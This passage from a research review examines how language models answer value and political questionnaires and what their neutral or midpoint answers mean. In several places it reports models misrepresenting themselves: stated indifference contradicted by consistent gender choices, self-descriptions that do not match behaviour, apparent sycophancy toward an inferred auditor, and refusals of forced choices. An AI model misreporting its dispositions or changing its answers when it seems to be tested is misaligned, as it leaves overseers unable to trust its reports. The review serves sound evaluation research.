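The correlation dropped sharply in the third set-up because many models were neutral in most of the dilemmas. A model that is neutral in 95% of them leaves only 150 decisions for ranking 16 values, so a correlation near zero is weak evidence about whether the model acts on its stated priorities. When the same dilemmas required a choice, the decisions followed those priorities more closely, so some of the neutral answers probably hid a preference. This inference is weaker for Llama 3.1, which mostly took sides even when it could stay neutral.

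However, the models do not apply their abstract rankings as firm rules. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking into its instructions and told it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. This often lowered the correlation, and consistently did so for the Claude models.

### Yes/no questions that favour "no"

Removing the middle answer can also introduce a new bias. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) gave five models 210 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The models answered as people described to them, either on a scale from 0 (completely oppose) to 10 (completely support) or by choosing one of two labels. To compare the formats, Lu and colleagues counted ratings above 5 as support and assigned ratings of 5 randomly to support or opposition.

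| Format | Support |
|---|---|
| Scale from 0 to 10 | 74.5% |
| "Yes" for support, "No" for opposition | 60.7% |
| 1 for support, 0 for opposition | 65.7% |
| 0 for support, 1 for opposition | 58.7% |

Support was lower in all three two-option formats, and statistical analysis showed no significant preference for the label 1. The language models therefore seem to have leaned towards opposition rather than towards that label. People may respond differently, since Lu and colleagues cite a survey of Honduran households in which respondents were more likely to say "yes" in a two-option format.

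Hidden opposition behind the midpoint answers could explain the whole 13.8-point drop in support only if midpoints made up at least 27.6% of all ratings. Half of the midpoints counted as support on the graded scale, so if every midpoint became a "no", support would fall by half their share. If there were fewer midpoints, the models must also have said "no" to some statements that they had rated above 5.

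A second experiment suggests that the loss of the midpoint is not the main cause. The same models judged whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative, but this time the graded scale ran from 1 to 6 and so had no midpoint. Positive judgements still fell from 39.9% on the scale to 24.6% when the models chose between the letters K and L, whose meanings Lu and colleagues alternated. The choice of labels also affected the results, with positive judgements rising to 59.3% when "No" meant positive.

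A forced answer can therefore stay the same when the labels change and still not reflect a lean on the topic. Reverse-keyed items, which state the opposite position, can reveal this, because a model that tends to disagree with whatever it reads would reject both legal abortion and a ban on it.

### A neutral option in tests of social bias

Tests of social bias often ask questions that the facts given don't settle, such as which of two equally qualified people to hire when only their gender differs. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave such questions to ten open models, with and without the option "Prefer not to answer". They presented the two people in both orders and measured the gap between how often a model favoured each side, so a model that chooses only by answer label has a gap of zero.

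Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the neutral option rarely moved the gap by more than five percentage points. Their published results for gender do not support this well, because the gap moved by at least five points in 23 of 50 cases. Fifteen of those cases came from the two tests where models chose the neutral option most often, and eight came from the other three. In one of those three tests, models chose the neutral option less than 20% of the time, so it could hardly have made much difference.

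In one test, models are asked which person should receive some benefit. The table shows four models' results, with the gaps in percentage points. In the forced version, all four gaps favour women.

| Model | Neutral answers when allowed | Gap when forced | Gap with the neutral option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.9% | 77.4 | 32.6 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 83.2% | 39.2 | 38.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.3% | 10.0 | 1.4 |
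| Qwen3 30B | 96.9% | 3.6 | 3.8 |

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 30B both declined to choose more than 90% of the time when that was an option. When they had to choose, Llama favoured the woman in about 89% of cases, while Qwen's choices were almost balanced. So the neutral answers masked a strong lean in Llama and at most a slight overall lean in Qwen. Qwen's small gap could come from random choices, a habit of picking a particular option label, or opposite leanings on different questions.

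The last column is harder to interpret because Marcuzzi and colleagues count a question as an even split if a model gives only neutral answers to it. Suppose a model is always neutral on 60% of questions and has a gap of 80 points on the rest. Its overall gap is then 32 points. A smaller overall gap may therefore mean only that the model was neutral on more questions, not that it leans less when it takes a side.

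Models also sometimes wrote that they were choosing at random. In the pairs where Llama 3.1 70B did so in both orders, it still picked the same gender 89.8% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice. The researchers found these cases by searching for keywords, which is imprecise, but the result suggests that a model's claim to be indifferent does not establish that it is.

Even so, the size of the lean depends partly on the prompt. All these results come from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. When the prompt asked for an immediate answer, Llama's forced gap fell from 77 points to 24. Reasoning may have strengthened the lean, as Marcuzzi and colleagues argue, or it may have weakened a tendency to favor certain answer labels, which had been hiding the lean.

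### Preferences inferred from forced pairs

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used forced choices to argue that language models have coherent value systems. They asked 23 models to compare pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each model had to say which state of the world it would prefer and was allowed to answer only A or B. For most experiments, they asked each question ten times with the two outcomes in each order and averaged the results.

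They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. Because answers vary, the utility of an outcome *x* is a normal distribution with mean *μ*(*x*) and variance *σ*²(*x*). The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is:

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, it is 84%. The fitting procedure finds the means and variances that best reproduce the averaged choices.

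The utilities predicted choices better in larger models. Larger models also gave fewer circular answers, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would be circular in 25% of sets of three outcomes, while the largest models' choices were circular in less than 1%.

The low rate is good evidence that the largest models' forced answers are not arbitrary overall. It is weaker evidence about choices between outcomes of similar value, because the list also contains outcomes as different as receiving a kayak and an asteroid devastating the Earth.

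The robustness checks have the same limit. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, changed the option labels and inserted long software logs. The utilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across these changes. But large differences between outcomes can keep a correlation high even if the model's preference reverses in many pairs with similar utilities.

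The paper's best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues object that GPT-4o expressed no such preference once they added a neutral option. *Utility Engineering* contains a possible reply, that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright even though its choices overall show one. The results for Llama 3.1 70B on gender make this plausible. The two studies also measured different things, since Khan and colleagues averaged ratings of one life against one life, while Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives.

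A ratio of ten to one need not reflect a strong preference, however. Mazeika and colleagues calculated it by fitting a curve to the utility of saving *N* people from each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

Suppose that *a* is 0.1 for both countries, so the number of lives hardly affects the model's choices, and that *b* is 0.23 higher for Japan. The exchange rate is then e^(0.23/0.1), or about 10. Yet with equal numbers of lives and variances that add up to 1, the model would choose Japan only 59% of the time. A slight preference can therefore produce a large exchange rate when quantity has little effect on the model's choices.

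### Whether always choosing "A" can mean indifference

If a model always picks the same label, it chooses each option 50% of the time across the two orders. Mazeika and colleagues treat this 50% as indifference, arguing that models use "always pick A" or "always pick B" to express indifference when they have no other way to do so. In their example, GPT-4o chose $10,000 over a car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. When the sum was $3,000, and the options were closer in value, it chose A in both orders.

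They also report that utilities fit the choices much better after averaging. This is weaker evidence, because their formula has no term for order. Averaging would remove the effect of any habit of favoring one label, so it could improve the fit whether or not that habit reflected indifference.

Two studies of economic choices support the idea that order mostly decides close calls. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position bias was concentrated where the two options had similar utilities. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that, at equal prices, every AI shopping agent tested almost always chose the first product. A price difference of at most 3.2% offset this advantage for price-sensitive models, but Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B required more than 80%. Position seems to break ties for the price-sensitive models, but it largely replaces price comparison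 in the other two.

Won and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with indifference. When they used Claude Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's command-line tool, it mostly gave the same letter under both labellings on 11 of the 18 dilemmas (61%). An indifferent model would do so on about 34% of dilemmas by chance. The share fell to 39% when they used Anthropic's API directly, and to 22% when they also enabled reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 100% to 22% when they changed its set-up and enabled reasoning.

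If the models had repeated the same letter because of a settled indifference between the options, a change of software should not have stopped them. But reasoning could have created a new preference, and Won and colleagues do not treat the later answers as the models' true values. They claim only that an average near 50% cannot be interpreted until researchers have ruled out a habit of choosing the same letter. They recommend reporting how often a model repeats its letter alongside any measure of how firmly it chooses.

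*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) forced models to choose between pairs of items in both orders, with varied wording and random labels, and found that several rankings predicted their choices better than a single one. A model that chooses each item 50% of the time may therefore have two strong preferences, following one ranking in half its answers and the opposite ranking in the other half.

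Some models also resist the forced format. Through the programming interface, Opus refused to answer 74 of the 720 questions from Won and colleagues, explaining that one letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation or that the decision was not its to make. In a separate run it refused 85 times, but it stopped refusing entirely when the researchers added instructions typical of an AI agent, which also changed which sides it chose. A forced answer may therefore replace an explicit "it depends" or a refusal to choose, and readers who see only the letters cannot tell when this has happened.

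## Does neutrality persist outside the questionnaire?

If a model chooses the midpoint only because of the questionnaire's format, it should take sides elsewhere, such as when writing an essay or advising a user. If it holds a considered neutral view or follows a general rule against taking sides, it should be neutral in both settings. The evidence is mixed. Some models are neutral in both, some are neutral only on the questionnaire, and some take sides on the questionnaire but look centrist when they decide on concrete proposals. Questionnaire scores are also a poor guide to what models write and recommend.

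### What each pattern implies

Economists distinguish stated preferences (what people say they want) from revealed preferences (what they choose). *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model states with the decisions it makes in detailed scenarios. The table shows what three possible patterns would imply for the explanations of neutral answers.

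| On the form | In use | Response habit | Trained rule | Considered view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | Unlikely to be the only cause | Fits | Fits |
| Neutral | Takes sides | Fits | Fits if the rule covers only direct questions about opinions | Fits only if the situation supplies a reason to choose |
| Takes sides | Neutral | A habit of agreeing could create the lean on the form | Fits if the form overrides the rule | Fits if the form has no neutral option |

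A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) had six models describe the person behind a set of survey questions. The models described a researcher, pollster or similar in 94% of the descriptions, and cited the multiple-choice format as the clue in 91%. A model that adapts to its audience could give neutral answers to a pollster but take a side when talking to a friend, even if it has no habit of choosing the midpoint.

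A model that is neutral both on the questionnaire and outside it could be following a rule or expressing a considered view. Giving it permission to take a side may help distinguish the two. When Fisher and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for political opinions, it presented several reasonable views in 98% of its replies. When the prompt assigned it a viewpoint, it did so in only 5% and openly took a side in 93%. This is consistent with neutrality being a default that users can override, but someone with moderate views can also argue a case on request.

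### The Political Compass Test in free text

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of the two settings. It uses the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", and four answers with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave models this test, 10 told the models to pick one of the answers.

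Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the propositions and the options without that instruction. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, failed to pick one for about a quarter of the propositions. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 of the invalid replies. In 95% of them, the model wrote that it could not express an opinion. 63% gave arguments for both sides, 22% gave arguments for one side, and only 6% were refusals to answer.

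These replies could come from a trained rule, but not from a habit of choosing the midpoint, because the test has no midpoint and the models were writing prose. Such a rule seems to have been stronger in the GPT-4 models than in the GPT-3.5 models. When the prompt required a choice, the GPT-3.5 models picked an option at least 80% of the time, while the GPT-4 models hardly ever did.

In the last experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each proposition, using ten different prompts. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed on the questionnaire but mostly disagreed in its writing. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing on the questionnaire to mostly agreeing in its writing on any proposition. This suggests a habit of agreeing on the questionnaire, a habit of disagreeing in writing, or both.

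These changes are weaker evidence about neutrality because the writing prompts also demanded a clear stance. Even so, GPT-3.5 took no side in 8.7% of its texts, compared with 1.9% of its answers on the questionnaire. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on tasks that resemble real use. Their later dataset, IssueBench, has 3,916 writing templates based on real user requests (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026), which produce 2.49 million prompts (*MillStone*, 2025).

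### Values in replies to ordinary questions

Song and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with the replies that models are likely to give in everyday use. They gave eight open models the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and the 44-item and 10-item versions of the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire.

The test of everyday use has 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people completed the shorter questionnaires and rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counts as expressing a value if its ratings correlated at 0.30 or higher with people's scores on that value.

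The models did not write replies of their own. Song and colleagues calculated how probable each model found each of the five replies and scored every value as follows:

score of a value = average over queries of (average log *P* of the replies that express the value)

Suppose two replies to one query express tradition, with log probabilities of −60 and −80. One reply to another query also expresses tradition, with a log probability of −50. The averages for the two queries are −70 and −50, and tradition's score is the average of those, −60. Ranking the ten values by score gives a profile that can be compared with the questionnaire's ranking. The table shows the average rank correlations across the eight models.

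| Rankings compared | Values | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Everyday replies and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Everyday replies and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The questionnaires agreed well with each other but poorly with the replies. Agreement with the replies varied widely between models, ranging from 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B to −0.08 for Qwen3 30B on the long values questionnaire. Longer replies have lower total probabilities, which could distort the scores, but the gap remained when Song and colleagues averaged over tokens instead. Among people whose data was not used to link replies to values, questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with, so the replies have some relation to what the questionnaires measure.

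One reason for the mismatch is that models can recognize what questionnaire items measure. Their average scores for identifying the value or trait behind an item were 0.69 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.09 for the everyday replies. When Song and colleagues reworded the items to hide their purpose, the questionnaires agreed better with the replies. Personas had shifted questionnaire scores in broadly the way human groups differ, but the shifts they caused in the replies did not resemble human differences overall.

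The study compares rankings, so it does not test neutral answers directly. It shows that models can have clear priorities on a questionnaire, such as benevolence over power, without showing them in their replies. The value a reply expressed explained about 4% of the variation in its score, no more than expected by chance. This does not necessarily mean the models were neutral, because a model that favours tradition in one reply and novelty in the next takes a side both times.

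### Neutral on the form, with or without neutrality in use

In the tests by Mahajan and colleagues, the Llama models were often neutral about abstract values but mostly took sides in dilemmas, whereas the Mistral 3 8B models stayed neutral. If the Llama models had picked "equal" or "depends" out of habit, they should have done so in the dilemmas too. Their change is consistent with a considered judgment that the answer depended on details, which the dilemmas supplied. The Mistral models' neutrality fits all three explanations, because the dilemmas were also multiple-choice questions.

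Asking a model for advice is closer to ordinary use than giving it a questionnaire. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, a manager who is afraid of layoffs asks whether to admit this to their team, who are worried too. For each scenario, ten people chose an action and 25 models each wrote advice 20 times.

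Even when people were evenly divided, a model's replies favoured the same action more than 91% of the time on average. A model choosing at random would give its more common recommendation in about 59% of 20 replies. The models' self-descriptions were also misleading. All 25 scored below the midpoint of 4 on a seven-point impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in scenarios that divided people.

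This is only partial evidence that neutrality disappears in use. Taubenfeld and colleagues told the models to commit to one action because models tend to hedge on dilemmas. The results therefore show what models recommend when a user insists on an answer, and they suggest that many models have a firm lean when they have to choose.

Models also have preferences when their choices have consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose, and all had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. This makes an assistant's claim to have no preferences less credible. But a model can prefer one task to another without having a view on abortion or taxes.

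A model that seems impartial on a questionnaire can also treat people unequally. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism and racism, then examined the reference letters the models wrote for men and women and the neighbourhoods they recommended to black and white users. Higher test scores did not go with more biased behaviour, and some of the correlations were negative, so the models that looked least prejudiced on the tests could be among the most biased in use. Rejecting a sexist statement takes a position, unlike choosing a midpoint, but inferring impartial behaviour from either answer is the same mistake.

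### Taking sides on the form but not in use

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared how models answer general political questions with how they vote on concrete proposals in Swiss politics. The general questions came from Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views. Each question has four answer options and no midpoint. The proposals came from 48 national referenda held between 2021 and 2026. Models read a short official summary of each proposal and voted yes or no.

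The eight models in the comparison agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist Die Mitte on the Smartvote questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referenda. Their position on the questionnaire did not predict how they voted. Tam proposes a similar contrast between forced tests and open-ended text, but Barmettler tested the same models on both the questionnaire and the referenda.

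Two of the models were centrist only in that they opposed most proposals. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A no vote keeps the law as it is, so this pattern could reflect caution about change or a habit of answering "no". Consistent caution is unlikely for Mistral, because its share of yes votes was 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, though it refused to answer many of the Romansh questions.

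The referenda are also an imperfect test of neutrality in use. The models still had to give a one-word answer, and voting with a centrist party is a political position. Some models may also have memorized the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority 98% of the time. If centrist parties usually back the winning side, memorization would make a model look centrist. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with voters on referenda held after a model's release, but there were few such votes.

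Gemini 3.1 Pro was neutral in both settings, refusing 84% of the Smartvote questions and 98% of the German referendum questions. Its refusals fell to 13% when it received the full text with arguments for and against, as we would expect if it had lacked information. But it also refused only 54% of the short summaries in Romansh, which a lack of information doesn't explain. A safety rule that works unevenly across languages explains both results better.

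A centrist score may not reflect any political view. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording and format per condition. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" almost 80% of the time, but its answers pointed left and right about equally often, so they cancelled out.

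Debevc and colleagues also told the models to answer as centrists. For Gemma 3 27B, the share of strong answers fell from about 60% to under 30%, but most of its answers still leaned towards the left and personal liberty. A model can therefore sound moderate while consistently favouring one side.

When the models wrote a free-text answer before choosing an option, their scores moved slightly further left and towards liberty on average, rather than towards the centre, though the difference was not statistically clear. This suggests that the models leaned that way on the questionnaire not only because they answered without explaining themselves. But they still had to choose one of the four options, so the experiment could not record a neutral conclusion.

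The study's practical tasks provide less information about neutrality. Political personas that moved test scores by several points had modest effects on how models classified hate speech. On 30 debate topics, these personas reduced the accuracy of sentiment labels by 9 to 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the centrist persona. These results show the effect of assigning a political role in a prompt, but Debevc and colleagues did not test whether a model's own score predicts its errors.

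### Who decides whether a text is neutral

A questionnaire answer is easy to count, but a person or another model has to judge whether an essay takes a side. The judge may not notice that the essay favors one side, or may mistake hedging for balance. How serious these errors are depends on what the judge has to decide.

Judges are reliable when a text takes a clear position. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort texts into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", and it matched human labels in at least 99% of cases. Taubenfeld and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's decisions and agreed with all of them. But the prompts in both studies had told the models to take a side. When two researchers in the Röttger study labelled 100 replies from models that had not picked an option, they disagreed on 18, mostly about whether a reply was a refusal. Findings about which side a model takes are therefore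 more reliable than findings that its text is balanced.

Hedging, directness and bias in the choice of facts are harder to code than a text's general stance. Debevc and colleagues searched the models' explanations for qualifying phrases and found them in 28.6% of the explanations, but this method cannot distinguish hedging from ordinary careful wording. The automated judges they tried agreed on a text's general stance but not on how direct it was. A text can also favor one side through its choice of facts, without stating a position. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) used an automatic detector for this kind of bias, but its results agreed only moderately with those of human annotators.

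Sorting texts by stance can also hide what they have in common. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) analysed 156,000 responses to the Political Compass Test from six models and found that the arguments were more alike than the options chosen. Two models may therefore choose opposite answers but give much the same reasons.

A model used as a judge may overlook the same things as the model it is judging. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models to describe their own behaviour, then had 151 people and three models rate what they wrote. On average, the models' descriptions barely correlated with the human ratings (0.09). The correlation was also near zero (−0.10) for deference, which includes withholding judgement, though with only 25 models this figure is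 imprecise. For responsiveness, a broad measure of being a good assistant, the descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones, so a researcher who used only model judges would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate.

Researchers have tried several remedies. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) applied a validated stance classifier to free-text answers to World Values Survey items. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used judges with different political leanings and defined neutrality in the prompt. *Clash of Languages* (2026) had people validate the neutral point of its scale for political texts. Song and colleagues avoided the problem by using replies that people had already linked to values, but their method cannot detect a balanced answer unless it is one of the five offered.

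*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) asked 7,434 people to rate replies to 200 prompts from Reddit users, and counted a reply as neutral if both political sides approved of it about equally. Every model except Grok received more approval from liberals than from conservatives, though the lean varied by issue. A text that presents both sides can therefore still seem partial to one of them. But an approval gap does not prove that the text is slanted, because the two sides may also differ in which facts they accept or how much they trust AI.

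## Writing questions that make neutrality informative

Researchers can make neutral answers easier to interpret by changing the questions, but no single change tests all three explanations. Removing the midpoint can reveal a lean, separate neutral options can distinguish a balanced view from a refusal, and added context can show what an "it depends" answer depends on. Two more elaborate methods have the model either compare statements that sound equally desirable or answer in words, which the researcher converts to a rating. Both gave better results than ordinary rating scales in some respects, but the models were playing people in those tests.

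### Asking with and without a midpoint

The simplest check is to ask each item twice, once with a midpoint and once without. Split-ballot surveys give the two versions to different people, but a model can answer both in separate conversations, so the researcher can compare its answers item by item. If the model chooses the midpoint when it is available but consistently picks the same side when it isn't, this suggests that the model leans to that side, but doesn't explain why it chose the midpoint.

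To remove the neutral option from a five-point scale, researchers should drop only the midpoint, so that the model can still give a mild answer. The prompt should still allow refusals. Researchers who add a neutral option need to vary its position, because many models favour the last option whatever it says. Marcuzzi and colleagues always put "Prefer not to answer" last. They found that a model's abstention rate was a poor guide to how strongly it favoured one group, so researchers need to ask the questions both with and without a neutral option.

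The main drawback of a forced choice is that it can introduce a new bias. *GYROval* quotes a warning from survey research that it "may substitute one type of response effect for another". The check also takes more queries, since two versions in two orders make four prompts per item. Researchers can offset some of the extra queries by repeating identical prompts fewer times. In one analysis that *GYROval* cites, going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

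### Splitting the neutral answer

Separate neutral options can distinguish answers that a midpoint combines. The table shows four, with suggested wordings.

| Option | Possible wording | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced view | "I have a view, and it is in the middle." | A considered moderate view |
| No view | "I have no view on this." | A missing answer |
| Depends | "It depends on the circumstances." | An item that leaves out too much |
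| Decline | "I would rather not take a side." | A trained rule, or another reason not to disclose a view |

Mahajan and colleagues offered two neutral options, "equal preference" and "depends". Gemma 3 4B chose "equal preference" in about 70% of cases, while Qwen3 8B mostly chose "depends" when comparing abstract values. A single neutral option would have hidden this difference.

The chosen option is only the model's description of its own answer, and a model may choose "it depends" because training rewarded similar phrases. Researchers can test the description by changing the prompt. A model that chose "it depends" should take a side once the prompt specifies the circumstances, and one that declined because of a default rule should answer when given permission. Researchers should also vary the order of the four options, so that a habit of picking the third isn't mistaken for a balanced view.

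Extra neutral options make neutral answers more likely by chance. A model that answers at random is neutral 20% of the time on a five-point scale, but 50% of the time when four of the eight options are neutral. Such options may also discourage people from thinking. Across nine experiments, Krosnick and colleagues found that "no opinion" options appealed most to the least educated respondents.

A follow-up question avoids both problems. The model first answers on the original scale, and the researcher asks what it meant only if the answer was neutral. The British study *Middle alternatives revisited* did this with people, and its results changed significantly when midpoint answers that meant "don't know" were moved out of the midpoint. The first answer stays comparable with human data. But the model's explanation may be a justification made up afterwards, because its first answer is already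 part of the text it is continuing.

### Supplying the missing circumstances

Adding context to an item tests whether a model is neutral because the item leaves out information needed to answer it. Context can also clarify unfamiliar words. In a pilot for *LKValues* (2026), a project on Sri Lankan values, many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important when asked directly, but endorsed it more strongly in a scenario-style question. The paper suggests that they gave the low ratings because they didn't know the term, not because they rejected the value.

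*GYROval* uses only scenarios, each with two legitimate courses of action. A model's score is the share of its choices that fall on one side of a cultural dimension. The models' ranking held when the role or topic changed. It also held across languages and temperatures, which the researchers varied for 11 of the 20 models. But the scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale, so a score of 0.5, which looks neutral, might become 0.7 in another set-up. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for deciding whether one is neutral. Because each scenario has only two options, the scores also can't record an undecided answer.

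Too much context can make the answer obvious. If a toddler is about to run into a busy road, almost everyone would put obedience before independence, so the answer shows only that the model understood the situation.

A graded series of contexts would be more informative. A researcher could ask whether obedience or independence matters more for a child aged 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 or 17, and record the age at which the model switches from obedience to independence. Suppose two models both choose the midpoint when the statement gives no age. If one switches at 9 and the other at 15, both have a view that the original scale missed, and the second gives more weight to obedience. A model that stays neutral at every age is more likely to be following a rule or habit. Some models may switch more than once, since Ajayi and colleagues found that models often reversed their choices as one option steadily improved.

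Scenarios may also measure something different from the original questionnaire. *GYROval* cites a study of 35 model set-ups that compared value scores from the Portrait Values Questionnaire with those from free-text replies to situations. The median rank correlation, based on 14 cases, was 0.04. A clear answer to a scenario therefore doesn't show how to interpret a model's midpoint answer on the questionnaire.

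### Balancing the keying

Equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed items help separate a moderate score from a habit of agreeing or disagreeing. Since some models misread negated sentences, a reverse-keyed item should state the opposite position without negation. "Old customs should give way when they are inconvenient" is safer than "I do not respect tradition". Negation is only part of the problem, though. When Meyer and colleagues left out the negated reverse-keyed items in their personality questionnaire, their main correlations changed by at most 0.08.

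Reverse keying has drawbacks. Meyer and colleagues note that it is thought to make questionnaires for people slightly less valid. It is also hard to do for values, because many have no exact opposite. For example, someone can agree both that tradition matters and that new ideas matter without contradiction.

Meyer and colleagues suggest an alternative that takes less work, though they have not tested it. They would keep the items and reverse the response scale on half of them. A model that tends to answer 5 would then strongly agree with half the items and strongly disagree with the rest. This would reveal a bias toward a number or position, but not a bias toward the word "agree", because the word moves with the scale.

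Neither approach detects a habit of choosing the midpoint. Balanced keying also leaves social desirability bias in the score. A model that claims to be kind and denies being rude gives opposite answers to the positively and negatively keyed items, just as a genuinely kind respondent would.

### Pairing equally desirable statements

To reduce social desirability bias, researchers can ask which of two equally attractive statements fits better. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a personality questionnaire this way:

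1. They started with 98 statements about five traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness.
2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated 30 times how desirable every statement is for an adult, from 1 to 9. The researchers averaged the 60 ratings.
3. An optimization program chose 30 pairs with the smallest possible gaps in desirability. The two statements in a pair concern different traits, and each trait appears 12 times.
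4. Respondents compare the statements on a seven-point scale, from "LEFT statement describes me much more accurately" to the same for the right. Option 4 is "About the same".

The largest gap within a pair was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03. One pair is "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily", both rated 8.07. A respondent who wants to impress has little reason to choose one over the other.

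The ratings came from models, but they seem to match human judgements. On a separate list of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's. Contested political values would be harder to match, because groups may disagree about what is desirable. Okada and colleagues warn that the ratings may reflect majority norms and recommend collecting new ratings for each culture and subject.

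Other forced-choice formats have no midpoint. *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes formats in which respondents read a block of statements and choose the best fit, rank all of them, or choose the best and worst fits. Choosing the best and worst of four statements determines five of the six pairwise comparisons between them.

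### Why raw forced-choice scores mislead

Suppose a researcher gives a trait one point each time the respondent chooses its statement. With 30 pairs, every respondent's points add up to 30, so a higher score on one trait means a lower score on another. Such scores, which psychologists call ipsative, show a respondent's relative priorities but not how strong any of them is.

Two respondents can therefore get the same score for different reasons. Both may choose the first statement in a pair because it fits them slightly better than the second, even though one respondent finds that both statements fit well and the other finds that both fit badly. If the pairs concerned values, a model that endorses every value could get the same score as one that endorses none. Such scores may be acceptable for ranking one model's priorities, but not for deciding which of two models values tradition more.

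### Recovering levels from comparisons

Thurstonian item response theory, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, is a statistical way round this problem. It assumes that each statement has a utility for the respondent, meaning how well it fits, and that the answer depends on the difference between the two utilities:

*μ* = *a* × *θ*

*η* = (*μ* of the right statement − *μ* of the left statement) / √2

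P(answer is *k* or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*η* − *κ*ₖ₋₁)), for *k* from 2 to 7

- *θ* is the respondent's level on the trait, where 0 is average.
- *a* is how strongly the statement reflects the trait. It is negative for reverse-keyed statements.
- *κ*₁ to *κ*₆ are the thresholds between neighbouring answers.

Suppose a respondent with a conscientiousness of 1.5 and an extraversion of −0.5 sees "Get chores done right away" on the left and "Make friends easily" on the right. If both statements have a strength of 1, their utilities are 1.5 and −0.5, so *η* is −2/√2, or about −1.41. If the thresholds on either side of "About the same" are −0.5 and 0.5, the respondent has a 71% chance of favouring the left statement, a 16% chance of answering "About the same" and a 13% chance of favouring the right one.

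Now suppose the wish to look good adds 2 to both utilities. Both ratings would tend to rise on separate rating scales, but the additions cancel out in the comparison, so the probabilities stay the same.

This pair reveals only the difference between the traits. Someone with levels of 2.5 and 0.5 would have the same chances. To recover the levels, the method needs pairs that weight the traits differently. Suppose another pair covers the same traits, but its extraversion statement has a strength of 2. Without the √2, the two utility differences are:

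*θ*(extraversion) − *θ*(conscientiousness) = −2

2 × *θ*(extraversion) − *θ*(conscientiousness) = −2.5

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives an extraversion of −0.5, and substituting that into the first gives a conscientiousness of 1.5. For the respondent with levels of 2.5 and 0.5, the second difference would be −1.5, so the two respondents can now be told apart. Real answers are noisy and the strengths are unknown, so Okada and colleagues estimated strengths, thresholds and trait levels together from all the models' answers, which put the models' scores on a common scale.

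### How well the paired format worked

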